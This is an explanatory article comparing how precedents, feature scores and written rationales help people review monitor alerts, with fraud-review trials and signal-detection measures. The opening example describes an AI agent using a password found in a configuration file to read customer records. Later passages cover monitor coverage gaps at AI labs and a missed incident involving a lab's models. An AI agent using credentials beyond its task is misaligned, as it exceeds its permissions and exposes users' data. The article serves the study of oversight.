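# Similar past cases as explanations for people who review AI monitor alerts

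## What a reviewer of monitor alerts decides and how the decisions are scored

Banks, online platforms and AI developers run automated monitors, programs that read a stream of items and give each one a verdict. The items may be card payments, posts, or the logs of AI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line or a web browser). A monitor clears most items, and usually nobody looks at those again. It sends the rest to a human reviewer as alerts. The reviewer either upholds an alert, which can block a payment or shut down an agent, or dismisses it as a false alarm, meaning that the item broke no rule.

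Many review tools show an explanation beside the verdict, meant to help the reviewer notice when the monitor is wrong. Three formats are common. Feature attribution uses scores or highlights to show how much each part of the item contributed to the verdict. A written rationale explains in free text why the monitor flagged or cleared the item. A precedent-based explanation, which research papers call example-based or case-based, shows precedents, which are similar past items with recorded decisions. Studies have to test whether precedents help reviewers catch a monitor's mistakes better than feature attribution or written rationales do, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as catching a mistake.

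### One alert, explained three ways

Suppose an engineer at a software company asks an AI agent to repair a failing test in the billing system. The agent reads the test, opens a configuration file, finds a database password in it, connects to the live customer database, reads forty rows and then repairs the test. When the session ends, the monitor reads the log and flags the session with the category "credentials used beyond the task" and the severity "high". (OpenAI's internal monitor for coding agents also attaches a category and a severity, according to IT Brief UK.) The company's rule is that agents may use only passwords that a user has given them for the task. The reviewer has a few minutes to decide whether the session broke this rule.

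The alert is a false alarm. The engineer's request linked to a ticket in a separate system, which contains instructions for the agent to use a specific read-only database account. The monitor never read the ticket, and the reviewer can find out that the alert is false only by opening the ticket.

With feature attribution, the reviewer sees a bar chart with 0.41 for opening the configuration file, 0.33 for the connection to a live database, 0.17 for a request that never mentions a database, and small amounts for everything else. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used bars of this kind for data in tables and coloured words for text. The scores show what moved the model, but not the company's rule. Drawing on earlier theoretical work, Chen and colleagues point out that to catch an error, a person has to compare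 the model's reasoning with an independent idea of how such cases should come out. In this alert, the 0.17 is the most useful clue even though it is the smallest of the three main scores, because a reviewer who wonders why the request doesn't mention a database may look for a ticket.

A written rationale gives the argument for a verdict. It might read: "The agent found a password in a configuration file and used it to read customer records. The user had asked only for a test repair. Nobody had authorised database access." Monitors built on language models produce such text easily. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), for example, tested three language models as monitors, and each gave a yes-or-no verdict with an explanation. A reviewer can check a rationale one sentence at a time, which is an advantage. In the example above, the first sentence is true, the second accurately describes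 the request, and the third is false. But the session log doesn't contradict the third sentence, so a reviewer who checks the rationale only against the log will find it sound. A model can also write a fluent argument for a wrong verdict, and the argument may not describe how the model reached that verdict.

With precedents, the reviewer sees two earlier sessions. In March an agent took a password from a configuration file and read live customer records, and reviewers upheld the alert. In May another agent did the same thing, but a ticket had named the account, and reviewers dismissed the alert. The pair shows how similar items turned out. The May session is a contrast example, a precedent whose outcome differs from the monitor's present verdict. Anyone who compares the two sessions will notice that only the May session had a ticket naming the account, and will probably check whether the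 present session has one.

This invented case favors precedents because somebody had recorded the May session and the search found it. A search that matched on vocabulary might have returned five sessions about billing and none about passwords. The recorded outcomes also have to be trustworthy. If earlier reviewers accepted the monitor's verdicts without checking them, their decisions repeat its errors and make those errors look like independent human judgments. Precedents therefore need adjudicated labels, which are outcomes that someone settled by careful review without simply copying the monitor. Chen and colleagues showed participants the two most similar past items, each with the model's prediction and the true answer, so participants could see where the model had already been wrong on a similar item. Reviewers could not see this if the display showed only the monitor's old verdicts.

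### What reaches the reviewer

How much similar past cases can help a reviewer depends on what is in the queue. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 agent sessions, of which 50 are violations. It flags 90% of the violations and 2% of the other 9,950 sessions, which produces 244 alerts, 45 of them true and 199 false. It clears the remaining 9,756 sessions, including 5 violations that it missed.

Only about 18% of the alerts are true, although the monitor sounds accurate. People tend to misjudge such figures because they underweight how rare the event is, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) gives the standard medical example. If 1% of screened women have breast cancer, and mammograms detect 80% of cancers and correctly clear 90% of healthy women, then only about 7% of women with a positive result have cancer. Physicians get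 this wrong too, often by answering 80%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. For both this network and the agent monitor, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Cutting the agent monitor's false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would lift the share of true alerts from 18% to 69%, while raising its detection rate from 90% to 100% would lift that share only to 20%. Axelsson expected that a security officer faced with mostly false alarms would soon ignore them all, but based this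 on studies of people running industrial plants because nobody had yet tested it with intrusion alarms.

A reviewer who reads all 244 alerts can correct up to 199 mistakes. Better explanations can't help with the 5 missed cases, because the reviewer never sees them. Real reviewers often read only some of the alerts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50.

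Statistics about alerts also leave out missed cases. Facebook (2021) announced that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had detected over 97% before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. The company added that this rate does not show what it is missing. A post that neither the systems nor the users found is not counted in the rate at all. Facebook preferred prevalence, which the *Prevalence* page of its parent company, Meta, defines as the estimated percentage of all views that were of violating content. This measure includes violations that the company missed.

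To estimate missed cases, someone has to sample the cleared items. Lawyers do this in court cases where software has sorted millions of documents into relevant and irrelevant. They draw a random sample from the documents marked irrelevant and count how many are relevant. This procedure is called the elusion test, and the law firm Hunton describes a case in which a court found it reasonable. The test is less informative when relevant items are very rare. With 5 missed cases among 9,756 cleared sessions, a random audit of 500 sessions would find about 0.26 missed cases on average. Roughly three audits in four would find none, and a manager could wrongly conclude that no cases were missed. For a 95% chance of finding even one, auditors would have to read about 4,400 sessions. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic legal discovery, notes that random samples large enough for useful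 estimates become a burden when relevant documents are scarce.

Weighted sampling can find more missed cases with the same number of readings. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that samples widely viewed and risky content more heavily, then corrects for the unequal chances so that the estimate stays right on average. Suppose that 4 of the 5 missed cases are among the 500 cleared sessions with the highest suspicion scores. Auditors who read 400 of those sessions and 100 of the remaining 9,256 would expect to find about 3.2 missed cases in the same 500 readings. In the estimate, each case found in the high-scoring group counts as 1.25 cases, and each case found in the remainder counts as about 93. The method works well when the monitor gave the missed cases high scores, but the fifth case, which got a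 low score, still has only about a 1% chance of being read.

Some violations go undetected because nobody screened the item. When Anthropic searched its records for cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, the first search left out a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling transcripts to share with the outside evaluator METR, and a scan of them found a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

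### Sensitivity and criterion

The percentage of right decisions is a natural but poor score for the alerts that reach a person. A reviewer who dismissed all 244 alerts in the example without reading them would be right 199 times, or 82% of the time.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint tone in noise, gives better measures. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it to study how people find errors in the output of AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as a signal detection task, where the overseer must first notice relevant cues that a bad interface can hide. The theory assumes that each item gives the observer some amount of evidence, and that the observer says "yes" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains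 the two resulting measures in plain words. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average evidence from real signals and the average evidence from noise, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

For a reviewer of alerts, "yes" means upholding the alert. The hit rate is the share of true alerts that the reviewer upholds. The false-alarm rate is the share of the monitor's false alarms that the reviewer upholds, so it has nothing to do with the monitor's own 2%. Then

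d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.282 and z(0.3) is about −0.524.

A reviewer who upholds 90% of true alerts and 30% of false ones has a sensitivity of 1.282 + 0.524, or about 1.81, and a criterion of about −0.38. The negative value means the reviewer leans towards upholding alerts. On average, this reviewer upholds 40.5 true alerts and 59.7 false ones, so about 40% of the upheld alerts are true, compared with 18% of all incoming alerts.

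Suppose the company adds a new explanation format, and the reviewer then dismisses 90% of the false alarms instead of 70%. To tell whether the reviewer has become better at catching the monitor's mistakes, we also need to know how many true alerts the reviewer dismissed before and after the change.

| Reviewer | True alerts upheld | False alarms upheld | d' | c | Right decisions, of 244 | Upheld alerts that are true |
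|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 180 (74%) | 40% |
| After: only more sceptical | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | +0.38 | 211 (86%) | 61% |
| After: better at telling them apart | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 | 220 (90%) | 67% |

The sceptical reviewer tells true alerts from false ones exactly as well as before, but now has a higher threshold for upholding an alert and so dismisses 13.5 real violations instead of 4.5. Even so, the share of false alarms caught, the accuracy and the share of upheld alerts that are true have all gone up. An experiment that reported only these three figures would credit the new format with a gain that simply telling reviewers to be more suspicious of alerts could have produced. Tests of monitors can mislead in the same way, so *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* reports detection and false alarms side by side. On one of its test sets,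 the paper's method raised correct flags by the model GPT-5.6 Luna from 84% to 86% and false flags from 52% to 58%, which gives a slightly lower d'. With 50 samples of each kind, differences this small could easily be chance.

A shift in criterion can be worthwhile. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule for the best threshold, which is to multiply the odds that there is nothing to find by the ratio of what is at stake in a false alarm to what is at stake in a miss. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds that, for a reviewer who works behind a monitor, those odds should be the odds after the monitor's verdict. Among the 244 alerts they are 199 to 45, or 4.4 to 1. If wrongly upholding an alert is exactly as bad as wrongly dismissing one, the reviewer should uphold only when the evidence is at least 4.4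 times as likely from a violation as from an innocent session. With a d' of 1.81, that means a c of about +0.82, which is more sceptical than anyone in the table. If letting a violation go is twenty times as bad, the best c is about −0.84, which is more credulous than anyone in the table. An organisation can therefore decide where it wants the criterion, and can often move it with an instruction. An explanation would have to increase sensitivity, which is harder to do.

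One practical difficulty with these measures is that z is infinite at 0 and 1, and a reviewer who has seen only ten true alerts may well have upheld all ten. The usual remedy, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends, is to add half a case to the count of hits and one to the total, so that ten out of ten becomes 10.5/11, or about 95%.

c can also move when nobody's attitude has changed. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) asked 801 untrained people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some pairs showed different people whom commercial face recognition software had wrongly matched at lower, medium and higher security settings. From the lower setting to the higher, d' fell from 1.81 to 1.24 and c fell from 0.46 to 0.18, and the researchers describe the reviewers as having become less conservative.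 But they calculated all three hit rates from the same matching pairs, so the hit rate was 67% throughout, and only the false-alarm rate rose, from 8.5% to 21%. When the hit rate is fixed, a rise in the false-alarm rate always lowers both d' and c. The pairs also came in random order, so people are unlikely to have adopted a separate threshold for each setting. The simpler explanation is that the photographs were harder to tell apart at the higher settings. A comparison of explanation formats avoids this ambiguity if reviewers judge both true alerts and false alarms under every format.

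### Overreliance and underreliance

Much of the research on explanations calls these errors overreliance and underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and underreliance as rejecting correct AI advice. For alerts, overreliance means upholding a false alarm and underreliance means dismissing a true alert. The reviewer in the first row of the table overrelies on 30% of the false alarms and underrelies on 10% of the true alerts. In an audit of cleared sessions, overreliance means agreeing that a missed case is harmless. One source of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated verdict instead of checking the evidence oneself. But a reviewer who cannot tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones will make both errors, and changing the reviewer's attitude will not fix that.

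Agreement with the monitor is weak evidence of reliance, since the reviewer might have reached the same view alone. In some experiments, people therefore answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. von Felten and colleagues, following an earlier scheme, count only the cases in which the person's first answer conflicts with the AI's advice and one of the two is right. Abandoning a right answer for wrong advice is overreliance on the AI, and keeping a wrong answer despite right advice is too much self-reliance.

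Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, assembled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it disagreed and was wrong. If following correct advice counts as a hit, these averages give a d' of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6, which means people had little ability to tell good advice from bad and a strong tendency to ignore it. In the four datasets where some participants also saw explanations, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in either measure.

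Alert reviewers may well lean the other way, because they see the monitor's verdict before forming a view and so have no first answer to defend. Also, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, while moderation teams and fraud desks employ people who do the work every day.

### Three meanings of calibration

Researchers and moderation teams use "calibration" to mean three different things, and a new explanation format could improve one without changing the others.

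The first is how closely a reviewer's trust in the monitor matches how often the monitor is right. A reviewer who believes 60% of the alerts are true, when 18% are, trusts the monitor too much. Trust in this sense is an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis warn that measuring it reveals little about whether people rely on the right advice. A reviewer who knows the 18% figure can still uphold the wrong alerts.

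Calibration can also refer to a reviewer's confidence in his or her own decisions. If a reviewer is "80% sure" of each of a hundred decisions, about eighty should turn out right. A common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The reviewer states a probability that each alert is true, and the score is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for a true alert, 0 for a false alarm). If the reviewer gives 0.9 to an alert that proves true and 0.6 to one that proves false, the squared differences are 0.01 and 0.36, and the Brier score is 0.185. Lower scores are better, and a reviewer who answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25.

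A Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline. A reviewer who gave each of the 244 alerts a probability of 0.18 would be almost perfectly calibrated and would score about 0.15, which is better than the 0.185 above, without distinguishing true alerts from false ones. Trials that report Brier scores should therefore compare them with the score from giving every alert the base rate, and should also report d'.

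Moderation teams use "calibration" to mean agreement among reviewers. Microsoft's *Reviewer training* page doesn't use the term, but it describes periodic checks of decisions to make sure that reviewers apply the company's policies consistently. Agreement matters for fairness, but raw agreement rates can mislead when most alerts are false. Two reviewers who each dismissed nine alerts in ten at random would agree 82% of the time. If a search tool shows every reviewer the same badly chosen precedent, they may agree more often while making more mistakes.

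## Fraud alerts at a Dutch bank

In 2019, two researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology and one at the Dutch bank Rabobank published two studies about checking fraud alerts. They first tested feature attribution on students and found no significant gain. They then built a map of similar past cases, which four of the bank's fraud analysts tried and liked. Nobody measured whether the map improved the analysts' decisions. Later trials with fraud analysts tested feature scores instead.

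### SHAP scores in front of students

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is a common way to compute feature scores. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. If an item's features are revealed to a model one at a time, each feature changes the model's score by an amount that depends on the order. SHAP averages each feature's change over all possible orders.

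Suppose a fraud model gives a transaction a score of 0.10 with no information about it, 0.30 given only the amount, 0.20 given only the country, and 0.70 given both. The amount adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.35. The country adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.60, the difference between the starting score and the final one.

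Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, had 102 undergraduates act as alert reviewers. A model had used five facts from census data to predict that certain people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the students judged whether each prediction was right. They saw ten of these alerts twice, first with the model's confidence score and then with SHAP values added. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP values and 61% with them. This difference was not statistically significant, but that can happen when there is too little data, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points.

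One weakness of this design is that the students committed to an answer before they saw the SHAP values. In a second experiment, 57 people, mostly graduate and PhD students, therefore saw everything at once, with SHAP values on half of the alerts. This time a model had predicted Portuguese pupils' mathematics results from 13 facts about them. SHAP again made no significant difference, but this result is much less informative because the 95% interval for the main effect of SHAP runs from halving the odds of a right answer to multiplying them by 2.6.

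The participants paid attention to the scores. For one pupil, SHAP gave a large value to the number of absences, and 11 of the 29 people who saw this mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see it. So the scores changed what people thought about but didn't make them noticeably better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. In the first experiment, students wrote afterwards that they had relied mainly on the facts of the case, then on the model's confidence score. Some also cited the true outcome of a similar case, although the display had not shown them any similar cases.

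Neither experiment involved fraud or fraud analysts, although *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), a research agenda, cites the trial as a finding about fraud investigators. It also warns that results from untrained participants may not apply to trained professionals.

### A map of similar cases

*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) proposed showing reviewers how similar transactions had turned out, because a reviewer can know why a model flagged a transaction without knowing whether the model was right.

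The bank first assembles a case base of past transactions whose true outcome it knows. When an alert arrives, the software retrieves the k most similar transactions, and the analyst sets k with a slider. The software then draws the alert and its neighbours as points on a flat map using multidimensional scaling, which keeps the distances between points as close as possible to the measured differences between transactions. The colour of each neighbour shows whether it was really fraudulent. If an alert sits among transactions that proved legitimate, the analyst has a reason to doubt the model. The dashboard also shows the model's confidence and a SHAP bar chart of feature scores.

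The case base needs adjudicated labels, which banks don't always have. In money laundering, for example, banks never learn the truth about many transactions. Weerts and colleagues advise showing unverified cases in a separate colour. They also point out that old cases may mislead because fraudsters change their methods. They suggest later adding a time filter or a colour scale for the age of cases.

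### Four ways to measure similarity

Everything on the map depends on what "similar" means. All four of the measures that Weerts and colleagues compared use the weighted Euclidean distance between two cases a and b:

d(a, b) = √( Σ wⱼ (aⱼ − bⱼ)² )

Here j runs over the features, and wⱼ is the weight on feature j. The measures differ in what they compare and how they weight it.

| Measure | What it compares | Weight on each feature |
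|---|---|---|
| Feature values | The facts of the two cases | Equal |
| SHAP values | How much each fact moved the model's score | Equal |
| Globally weighted feature values | The facts of the two cases | The feature's average importance to the model across the data |
| Locally weighted feature values | The facts of the two cases | The feature's importance to the model for this alert |

Searching for similar cases by SHAP values can give quite different results from searching by feature values. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a model that first splits payments by whether the amount exceeds $10,000. Suppose it flags a payment of $10,400, and the case base holds otherwise identical payments of $9,900 and $45,000. The $9,900 payment is much closer by feature values, but the model sent it down a different path. The model may have treated the $10,400 and $45,000 payments in exactly the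 same way, in which case a search by SHAP values would return the $45,000 payment.

The SHAP neighbours help a reviewer judge whether the model tends to be right when it reasons as it did here. But a feature that the model never uses has a SHAP value of zero in every case, so it can't affect which cases the search returns. In the earlier example of the agent that read a customer database, the monitor never read tickets, so a search by SHAP values could not have favoured past sessions with a ticket. It might still have returned a mixture of violations and false alarms, which would have given the reviewer a reason to be careful but no indication of what to look for.

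### From neighbours to a confidence score

To estimate how useful the map could be, the researchers had to assume how a person would read it. They assumed that each fraudulent neighbour makes the analyst more confident that the alert is true, and that closer neighbours count for more. Each neighbour's weight is one divided by its distance:

c = Σ (yⱼ / dⱼ) / Σ (1 / dⱼ)

In this formula, c is the analyst's confidence that the alert is fraud (not the criterion, also written c), dⱼ is the distance to neighbour j, and yⱼ is 1 if that neighbour was fraudulent and 0 otherwise.

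Suppose an alert has three neighbours: a false alarm at distance 0.2, a fraud at 0.5 and another fraud at 1.0. Their weights are 5, 2 and 1. The frauds have a combined weight of 3 out of 8, so the confidence is 0.375. An analyst who ignored distance would count two frauds among three neighbours and get 0.67, which would change the decision if the threshold were one half.

The formula is sensitive to near-duplicates. If the false alarm were at distance 0.01, its weight would be 100 and the confidence would drop to about 0.03. The drop is reasonable if the two transactions really are almost the same, but not if the distance leaves out the feature that distinguishes them.

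### Simulated users and four analysts

The performance results in the second study came from simulated users. Weerts and colleagues trained a model on part of each dataset, ran it on new items and collected the ones it flagged. They applied the formula to each alert, using 1 to 500 neighbours, and compared the resulting confidence with the model's own. They measured performance by average precision, which is high when true alerts rank above false ones and, unlike accuracy, can't be raised by doubting all alerts equally.

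| Data | Simulated user compared with the model's own confidence | Best measure for finding neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes, from census data) | Worse on average, and better only within a narrow range of k | SHAP values |
| Phoneme (speech sounds) | Mostly better, typically with at least 20 neighbours | SHAP values |
| Churn (customers who leave a company) | Mostly better | Feature values, plain or locally weighted |
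| Fraud (transactions from a Dutch bank) | Mostly better, typically with at least 20 neighbours | SHAP values |

On all four datasets, simulated users who ignored the neighbours' distance did worst, so a display that listed only the neighbours' outcomes would omit useful information. The need for about 20 neighbours also counts against showing an analyst only the most similar case, as earlier researchers had proposed. An analyst can take in 20 coloured dots at a glance but can't read 20 case files, and how many precedents a content moderator needs is a separate question.

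These results show that the neighbours' outcomes often contained information that the model's confidence score lacked, but not that people would extract it. The simulated user weighed 500 neighbours, which would tire a person, and had no access to the transaction itself, which was the students' main source of evidence. Weerts and colleagues didn't simulate a user who had only SHAP scores, so the study doesn't compare the two formats. The only dataset in both studies is Adult, where SHAP scores didn't help the students and the simulated users mostly did worse when they relied on the map.

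The real users were four fraud analysts at Rabobank, who tried the dashboard one at a time while thinking aloud. They rated its usefulness at 5.64 out of 7 on average. Their comments suggested that the map showed what they already sensed about which fraud detection rules to trust, so the researchers expected it to help most with unfamiliar kinds of alert. The researchers did not test whether the analysts' decisions were right. Experiments that did measure people's accuracy with similar examples used everyday judgements, such as guessing incomes.

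### Later trials with fraud analysts

Feedzai, a company that makes fraud detection software, has since taken part in three trials with professional analysts. In the first (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021, *How can I choose an explainer?*), three analysts accepted or declined payments to an online retailer that the retailer's model was unsure about. They were right 62% of the time with the transaction data alone and 51% with the model's score added. When they also saw feature scores, they were right 57% to 60% of the time, depending on the method used, and SHAP did best. None of these gains over the data and model score was statistically significant. Half of the payments in the sample were fraudulent, a far higher share than the analysts saw in their normal work.

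Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the trial with the same three analysts and a more realistic setup. Each condition had 500 payments. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, and analysts could pass a doubtful one to a senior colleague. The researchers also added two placebo explanations. One showed randomly chosen features, and the other showed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

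They measured success mainly by "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer. They assumed that letting a fraudulent payment through costs three times its value, and that blocking an honest customer's payment costs 0.8 times its value. In the table below, d' and c (again the criterion) are calculated from the two rejection rates, and a higher c means analysts were more inclined to let payments through.

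| What analysts saw besides the transaction | Frauds rejected | Honest payments rejected | Accuracy | d' | c | Dollar regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.6% | 18.7% | 76.6% | 0.85 | 0.46 | 9.5% |
| Model's score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 82.2% | 1.16 | 0.60 | 8.9% |
| Score and SHAP | 38.4% | 10.6% | 81.9% | 0.95 | 0.77 | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 40.5% | 12.1% | 80.9% | 0.93 | 0.71 | 10.0% |
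| Score and LIME | 38.7% | 8.0% | 83.2% | 1.12 | 0.85 | 11.6% |
| Score and random features | 38.7% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 0.99 | 0.78 | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 29.9% | 9.5% | 81.2% | 0.78 | 0.92 | 9.7% |

LIME and TreeInterpreter are other feature attribution methods. LIME produced the highest accuracy in the table but also the largest financial loss. Analysts who saw its scores let more payments through and missed more fraud, and their sensitivity was no higher than with the model's score alone. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, and none of the three real methods differed significantly from the score alone on regret or accuracy.

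The real explanations did no better than the placebos, and they slowed analysts down. Analysts needed about 51 seconds per payment with the score alone and 67 seconds with SHAP. But they felt more certain with LIME, saying they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone. Some of the difference in speed may come from practice, because every analyst saw the conditions in the same order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last.

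In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for information closer to precedents. They wanted to see how the highlighted features matched their own or their team's past decisions, and how accurate an explanation had been on earlier transactions. Amarasinghe and colleagues list example-based explanations among the methods that still need testing in this setting.

Feedzai's most recent trial had more participants but still used feature scores as explanations. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. They compared giving reviewers no explanation with giving them one of eight versions of SHAP, which differ in what they substitute for a feature that the model is supposed not to know. No version reliably improved accuracy, although the estimates don't rule out a modest gain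 or loss. Several versions raised people's confidence in their decisions. Accuracy fell steeply when the model's score was far from the truth, which is when reviewers most need help.

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared simulated users with the real analysts in the trial by Amarasinghe and colleagues. The simulated users were models trained to judge the same payments from the same information. Like the analysts, they did not do significantly better with explanations than without. But their judgments predicted an analyst's decision on a particular payment no better than the fraud model's score did. Also, the overall match is between two null results, so it is weak support for the map, where simulated users showed a gain that nobody has looked for in real analysts.

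An experiment with an AI agent as the reviewer shows how similar cases can mislead. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) gave a language model 60 simulated transactions, half of them fraudulent, that were difficult for a fraud classifier to judge. For each, the agent could look up the classifier's score, its SHAP values, the accounts involved, and the distances to the two nearest fraudulent and two nearest legitimate cases. The agent was right 65% of the time, whereas always following the classifier would have been right 72% of the time. It overruled the classifier eight times, six of them wrongly. Each time, it judged a suspected fraud legitimate and noted that the nearest legitimate case was closer than the nearest fraudulent one.

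In one of these mistakes, the nearest legitimate case was at distance 0.014 and the nearest fraud at 0.072. From these distances, the formula in the Dutch study gives a confidence of 0.16 that the transaction is fraud, so a simulated user would have made the same mistake. Sharma measured distance by feature values and always retrieved two cases of each kind, so the agent could not learn from the number of frauds nearby. Legitimate transactions are also far more common, so the nearest one tends to be closer by chance. A human analyst might have noticed these problems, but the experiment did not include one.

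## Judging incomes and professions with two similar examples or feature weights

Chen and colleagues measured whether similar examples made people more accurate, which nobody checked for the Dutch bank's map of similar cases. Their study covered everyday judgements and had only 26 participants. The participants were right more often with two similar examples than with feature weights. Most of the advantage came from items where the AI was wrong and had also been wrong about both examples.

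### The tasks and the two displays

Half of the participants judged whether a person in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, using nine facts such as age, occupation and weekly working hours. The other half read short online biographies and judged whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. In both tasks the AI was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

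The feature weights came from LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many altered copies of an item, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the feature weights. Suppose a model gives a biography a 0.70 chance of describing a professor. Without the word "lecture" the chance is 0.40, without "clinic" it is 0.80, and without either it is 0.50. A linear formula fits these four results exactly, with a weight of +0.30 for "lecture" and −0.10 for "clinic". With real models the fit is only approximate, because the effect of one word can depend on another. The weights also depend on which altered copies LIME happens to generate, a source of uncertainty that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

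The similar examples were the two items in the model's training data closest to the one under review. To find them, the software compared facts about each person in the income task and word counts in the biographies. Participants saw both examples in full, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The instructions for the income task showed a 25-year-old pharmacy technician in California who worked 40 hours a week. Her two closest matches were a 23-year-old pharmacy technician and a 25-year-old surgical technologist, who also worked 40 hours a week in California. The AI had predicted an income below $50,000 for all three, and both matches earned less than that.

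Each participant practised on five items with feedback, then judged 16 items without the AI. They then judged the same 16 in a new order with the AI's predictions, eight with feature weights and eight with examples, while thinking aloud. Chen and colleagues chose the items so that the AI was wrong on 6 of the 16. Copying the true answer of a similar example would have been right about 63% of the time on incomes and 60% on professions, no better than following the AI, so participants had to reason about the examples to gain much from them.

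### Accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong

The table gives the share of right answers. The last two columns are calculated from the counts that Chen and colleagues published.

| Task and support | All items | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, no AI | 61.1% | 73% | 41% |
| Income, feature weights | 60.6% | 86% | 18% |
| Income, two examples | 71.1% | 91% | 38% |
| Professions, no AI | 60.0% | 68% | 47% |
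| Professions, feature weights | 64.4% | 89% | 23% |
| Professions, two examples | 71.2% | 85% | 49% |

With examples, participants were more accurate than they were unaided and more accurate than the AI, which was right 62.5% of the time. Researchers call this complementary performance, and most studies of people working with AI don't find it.

Across both tasks, participants were right on 114 of the 130 items that the AI got right, and this figure was the same for both formats. The difference in accuracy between the formats came entirely from the 78 items that the AI got wrong. Participants answered 34 of these correctly with examples and 16 with feature weights.

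Some of that gap existed before the participants saw any explanation. Working alone, they were right on 38 of the errors they later saw with examples, but on only 31 of those they later saw with feature weights. The number fell from 38 to 34 with examples and from 31 to 16 with feature weights. Examples let people benefit from the AI's correct predictions without losing much of their own ability to catch its errors.

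The income task has only two possible answers, so rejecting the AI's prediction means giving the other one, and sensitivity (d') can be calculated. If following a correct prediction counts as a hit, d' was 0.17 with feature weights and 1.03 with examples. Participants' unaided answers, scored by whether they agreed with the AI, give a d' of 0.39. Feature weights made people much more inclined to accept predictions but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Examples also made people more inclined to accept predictions, but improved their sensitivity.

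These are small numbers, and Chen and colleagues asked readers to treat their statistics as exploratory. The regressions compared examples and feature weights with no AI, not with each other. Examples showed an overall gain (p = 0.07 for incomes and 0.04 for professions). Feature weights made no significant difference overall, but they lowered accuracy on the AI's errors (p = 0.09 for incomes and p < 0.01 for professions).

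### Three routes to overriding the AI

Chen and colleagues used the recordings to identify three ways participants came to overrule a prediction. Participants often combined these, and the recordings can't show how much each one contributed.

Some participants had strong views of their own. One ignored the AI's prediction because they knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a good deal. Feature weights seemed to make people rely less on their own judgment. In the biography task, the weights appeared as coloured words in the text, and one participant complained that they made people "think less". Another described scanning the pink and blue words instead of reading. People shown examples could read the item first and look at the examples afterwards, or not at all.

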